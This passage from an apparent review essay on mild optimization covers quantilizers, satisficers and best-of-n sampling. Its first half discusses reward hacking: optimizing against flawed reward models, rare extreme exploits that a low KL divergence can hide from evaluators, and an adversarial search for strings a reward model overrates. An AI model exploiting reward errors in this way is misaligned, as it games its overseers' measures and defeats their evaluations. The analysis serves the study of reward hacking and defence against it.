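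Kwa and colleagues also analyse a chooser that draws at random from the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, and suggest that it could represent a satisficer. If it draws according to the base model's probabilities, the chooser is also a quantilizer. When the errors in the reward are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average true utility to the base model's level, because nearly all the responses above the threshold are there through error. Taylor's bound still limits the harm, but the quantilizer then takes on risk without improving average true utility over the base model.

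The proof shows that a harmful low-divergence policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. They worry more about holding the divergence at a fixed target, as some developers do. A model trained this way could earn more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme but no more frequent, while its other responses got worse.

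### Testing reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards from two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

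They also used an optimization program to search for text that Starling overrated. The best string it found scored 2.24, and the Llama model's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. If the Llama model were changed to give this response 1% of the time, its divergence from the original would be 13.35 nats, but average reward would rise by only about 0.026 (or 0.019, if calculated from the two rewards printed in the paper). This string was too improbable and its reward too low to produce catastrophic Goodhart, though a better search might find one that gains more reward for the same divergence.

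The calculation also shows that the divergence is a poor measure of the worst case. The probability of that string would rise by a factor of about 10⁵⁸⁰, while best-of-*n* with the same divergence of 13.35 nats would raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.7 million.

Light tails alone don't make a reward safe to optimize. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimizing the reward keeps improving true utility if the error and the utility both have light tails and are independent of each other, but they doubt that real errors are independent. In their counterexample, a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest-scoring responses are then all mediocre ones whose scores were raised by error. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton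 found that too much optimization reduced true performance.

### Too many draws

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the same decline in best-of-*n*. They prove that average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as the number of draws increases or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

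As an invented example, suppose the quality of a base model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The reward model scores them correctly, except that it adds a random bonus of up to a million points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on the largest ratio | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 | 9.05 |
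| 44 | 2.81 | 44 | 9.57 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 | 9.43 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 6.83 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 10,000 | 5.00 |

With up to 44 draws, most of the benefit comes from finding better responses. Beyond that, the chance of drawing an overrated response matters more, and with 10,000 draws the chosen response is almost always overrated. The same problem affects a quantilizer, which averages 9.69 with *q* = 0.03 but 5 with *q* = 0.001, because it then draws only overrated responses.

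Khalaf and colleagues describe two softer versions of best-of-*n*. Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* responses and picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, so its largest ratio is also at most *n*. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses. If it draws 16 on average, its largest ratio is 16, according to the formula Khalaf and colleagues derive for its distribution. They also provide HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the hacking threshold using examples with both true and predicted rewards.

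Their analysis replaces each reward with its percentile under the base model, which removes any heavy tail. Best-of-Poisson then has a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average reward. KL-penalized training aims for the policy with the lowest possible divergence, and on percentile rewards that policy's largest ratio is also limited. The ratio is about 16.1 when the policy matches the average reward of best-of-Poisson with sixteen draws. Developers could limit the ratio by bounding the reward, though Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce new errors. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

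Two papers test ways to correct the reward where it is least reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that look unlike the base model's typical output, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies a judge whose scores match the true reward on typical responses but are too high on a few rare ones. In tests on clinical notes and flattery, recalibrating the judge with the model's current outputs did not stop reward hacking, but choosing samples to include the rare overrated responses reduced it.

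### How much risk a low divergence allows

Suppose a base model causes a disaster once in a billion responses. Best-of-16 would cause one at most 16 times in a billion. But an evaluator who knew only that a model had the same KL divergence from the base model as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, could not rule out a disaster in 10.5% of responses. This is the highest probability that the divergence permits if we treat all disastrous responses as a single outcome.

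Sampling may not reveal the problem either. The last model in the heavy-tail table gives an exploitative response once in 100,000 tries. An evaluator who read 10,000 of its responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing no exploitative ones, and would then estimate the divergence as practically zero. Over a billion responses, the model would produce about 10,000 exploitative ones.

An evaluator with access to both models can calculate the probability ratio for each response and look for the largest ratio instead of the average. A ratio of 10 trillion would stand out, but the evaluator would see it only if the trained model produced a response with that ratio or a search found one.

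## Looking at how the choice was made

An evaluator can know every probability in a chooser's policy and still not know whether the chooser passed over better options or never noticed them. To find out, the evaluator has to see how the chooser made its choice. Economists have recorded, step by step, how people search for a good option, and some AI researchers have tried to detect goals inside neural networks.

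### Sums for money

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked students at New York University to choose among amounts of money, each written in words as a sum, such as "three plus nine minus four plus one". A student saw 10, 20 or 40 sums at a time, each with three or seven additions and subtractions. The average option was worth about $4 and none was worth more than $35. The best option was the largest amount, so the researchers could always tell when a student had missed it.

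In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost $3.12 per round on average, or 17% of what they could have had.

Another version, with 76 students, also recorded the search. Students could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. They were paid for whatever they had selected at one random moment, which they learned only afterwards. Delaying a switch to a better option risked being paid for the worse one, so it made sense to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. Caplin and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of selections as a record of what each student thought best at each moment.

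| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best, ordinary version | Missed the best, recorded version | Estimated threshold, recorded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

Students did worse in the recorded version, partly because of the time limit. Averaged over the six rows, they missed the best option 33.7% of the time in the ordinary version, 39.5% when the researchers added a two-minute limit to it, and 43.6% in the recorded version. The rest of the difference probably comes from how students were paid, because the longer a student searched, the more likely the random moment had already passed.

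### What final choices could not show

These failure rates don't show that anyone satisficed. A satisficer that always searches in the same order makes the same choices as some maximizer, and if the order can change freely, satisficing fits any choices. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove the second claim in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* by supposing that every option is good enough, so that whatever somebody chose was the first thing they saw.

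The theory of satisficing makes testable predictions if every option has some chance of coming first in the search. A good enough option will then sometimes be chosen from any set that contains it. If somebody picks B over C only half the time, B must be good enough, so they should also sometimes pick B over a third option, A. But even perfect choice data cannot distinguish a satisficer from somebody who examines every option, regards all the good enough ones as equal and picks one at random.

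The recorded selections allow two direct tests. If students examine the options one by one, each new selection should be worth more than the last. If they also have a threshold, they should keep searching until their selection is worth more than the threshold.

In a companion paper on the theory, Caplin and Dean describe somebody choosing between X and Y who selects X and then switches to Y. The switch shows that Y is better and that X wasn't good enough to stop the search. If the same person later settles on X from a set of X, Y and Z, no fixed threshold can explain it, because someone who has found nothing good enough should search the whole set and find Y. Without the record of the switch, an observer would see only that the person finally chose Y from one set and X from the other, which a change in search order could explain.

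The students passed both tests fairly well. For almost 70% of them, more than 90% of switches were consistent with moving to a higher amount, and 68 of the 76 did clearly better on this test than random switching would. The researchers then estimated one threshold for each combination of set size and difficulty. They counted a student as having stopped only if the student pressed the button to finish while a better option remained. The thresholds correctly predicted whether a student would stop or continue about 86% of the time for simple sums and 78% for complicated ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

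A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted the students' behavior badly. Those who started by finding a large amount stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took the longest.

### Tired maximizers

A maximizer who finds arithmetic tiresome would also stop early. Caplin and colleagues prove that if each sum takes the same effort, the best policy in the ordinary version is to stop at a fixed threshold, where the expected gain from one more sum is just worth the effort. Under this policy, the threshold should fall as the sums get harder but shouldn't depend on the number of options. The students' thresholds did fall with harder sums, but they also rose with the number of options.

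In the ordinary version, the threshold for simple sums was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. Given the distribution of amounts, examining one more option gains about 32 cents on average at the lower threshold and 7 cents at the higher one. Both thresholds could be optimal only if the searcher found the same kind of sum nearly five times as tiresome with 10 options as with 40.

In the recorded version, the best threshold falls over time, but the researchers found no evidence that the students lowered theirs. They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed. Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, have since developed the theory of satisficers whose threshold depends on the set of options.

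### Stopping early or getting sums wrong

The students might instead have examined every sum and got some wrong. Caplin and colleagues modelled this by adding a random error to each amount and assuming that the student picks whichever looks largest. They used a standard distribution of errors that makes the choices exactly those of a Boltzmann policy, which is the model of imperfection that MEG uses. They considered the noisy maximizer's mistakes implausible for this task, because a noisy maximizer is as likely to make a large mistake as a small one.

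The errors had to be very large to fit the choices. In the hardest condition, their standard deviation was $7.25, while the average option was worth $4. The paper reports that simulated students with these errors lost only $2.48 per round, while real students lost $8.30, and it treats this as evidence against the model.

That comparison is doubtful because, as we saw when deriving MEG, the best-fitting Boltzmann policy has the same average payoff as the choices it fits, so there should be no gap. We calculate that errors of this size would cost about $8 per round with 40 options. The experiment's data are public, so somebody could check.

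The recorded switches are stronger evidence against the error model. Depending on the condition, between 82% and 97% of switches were consistent with moving to a better option, which was more than the error model predicted in all six conditions. Assuming larger errors would only make the model's predictions worse, because students who often misjudged sums by several dollars would often switch to a worse option. MEG, which uses only final choices, would treat the students' losses as noise, although the recorded switches suggest an orderly search that stopped early.

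### Following eyes and clicks

A record of selections leaves out the options that somebody examined and rejected. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, explains that a full record of the search could test predictions about satisficers. A satisficer should choose the last option it examined, unless it has examined them all. It should also be more likely to stop when the best option so far is a good one.

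*Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, 2021) tracked the eyes of 49 people choosing among 9 to 36 snacks. People didn't look at every snack, so they weren't maximizing over the whole set. Strict satisficing doesn't explain their behavior either, because they chose the last snack they looked at only about half the time and often looked back at earlier ones.

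In a looser version of satisficing, the chance of stopping rises with time and with the value of the best snack seen. This model fitted the choices and response times slightly better than its rivals. The best overall account was a model in which people gradually accumulate evidence for each snack relative to the others, because it also explained why people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longest. In an eye-tracking study of choices made under time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) also found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

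Evidence from real shopping is less favourable to satisficing. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) found that whether shoppers kept searching didn't depend on the prices they had already seen. The pattern of their returns to earlier options also counted against a model in which shoppers check options one by one and know the distribution of prices. The data better fitted a model in which shoppers decide in advance how many options to examine and then take the best. This is best-of-*n*, a weak optimizer, so people who look like satisficers in one setting may search differently in another.

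### Reading goals from inside a network

Researchers can't pay a neural network to select the best option it has found so far, but they can record its internal activity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from a definition based on behaviour. One way to produce a policy is to generate a random reward function and find a near-optimal policy for it. Another is to pick a policy at random. The paper defines a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the first method is more likely to produce it than the second.

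Calculating this ratio directly would take far too long, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each method. If the classifier gives a new policy a probability *p* of coming from a reward function, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). A policy with *p* = 0.9 scores 9. They also compare ordinary reward functions with sparse ones, which reward only a few states. They expect sparse rewards to produce more goal-directed policies, because the system has to plan further ahead to get any reward.

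In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, which optimal policies seldom did. The method did less well in a taxi-driving game. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's moves so that the taxi got stuck in loops, its goal-directedness scores from the classifiers stayed about the same.

The classifiers in these two tests took only policies as input. For a test on model internals, Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. The researchers treated learning from few tokens as the counterpart of a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to recognize the kind of training from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it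 processes text.

Xu and Rivera also tested the classifier on models trained on a different set of problems. It ranked them in the expected order, from one-token training as the sparsest to all-token training as the least sparse. Its accuracy was above 70% for all-token training. It classified a model trained by direct preference optimization, which gives one signal per sequence of text, as sparse about 66% of the time, a result they call tentative.

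This is evidence that training leaves detectable traces inside a model, but weak evidence about goals. All the copies learned to predict mathematical text, but they got different amounts of feedback from each example, so the classifier may be detecting only how far training had changed the model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way to check whether a complex system is goal-directed. Their classifiers also have no category for a system that ranks its options and then does not choose the best one, so they would have to put a quantilizer in a category meant for another kind of system.

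### Could a probe find a goal at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, raise two further objections to probing model internals. One is that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. The other is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse might learn to look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow.

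To support the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and used a second classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This doesn't contradict Xu and Rivera's result, because Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations instead of weights. Their models also started as copies of the same network, which probably makes their internal activity easier to compare.

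Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) on mice, whose brain cells tracked progress through a task. The mice didn't need to represent the goal to reach it. A probe for the goal might find nothing in such a brain, while a probe for progress might succeed.

A network may not contain an explicit search process either. Xu and Rivera cite Veit and colleagues (2016), who found that residual networks, a common design, behave like collections of short paths that training updates fairly independently. They think this would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. A language model can also search by writing out its reasoning. This is easier to record, but the written reasoning may not match what the model does, as the biochemical experiments described earlier suggest.

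### What would mark a chooser as mild by design

Stopping a search early isn't enough to make someone a mild optimizer. Caplin and colleagues' students nearly always chose the best option they had found, and the people in the snack experiment chose the highest-rated snack they had looked at 84% of the time. Caplin and colleagues wrote their sums in words because students made hardly any mistakes when the options were purely numerical. The students therefore seem to have satisficed because searching took effort, which makes them weak optimizers rather than mild ones.

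A system that is mild by design still applies its stopping rule or random draw when it has already identified better options. To test a satisficer, an evaluator could list an acceptable option first and the best option second, with both values already worked out. If the system's rule is to take the first acceptable option, it should still choose the first one.

To distinguish a quantilizer that draws from the best 64 of 1,024 actions from the weak and confused optimizers described earlier, the evaluator would have to look at how each system scores the actions, because all three can have exactly the same policy. The quantilizer should give the 64 actions different and accurate scores, then ignore the differences in the final draw. The other two systems should give them equal scores, or scores too crude to tell them apart.

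A probe might find a score that the system never uses, so the evaluator should also change the scores and see what happens. If we raise the internal score of one of the 64 actions above the rest, the quantilizer should still choose it one time in 64, while the weak and confused optimizers should now choose it every time. Neither Xu and Rivera nor Rajcic and Søgaard tried a test like this.

Even a clear result would leave the base distribution unexamined. Taylor's bound limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to that distribution, and two quantilizers with the same mechanism can draw from distributions that differ greatly in how often their actions lead to disaster. Telling the two apart requires finding out how often actions drawn from each base distribution cause harm.

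A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option depends on its search order in the same way, and a record of the search can show that order. About 53% of the students in the recorded version worked down the screen from the top, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was near the bottom. But the record can't show whether the acceptable options near the top are harmless.
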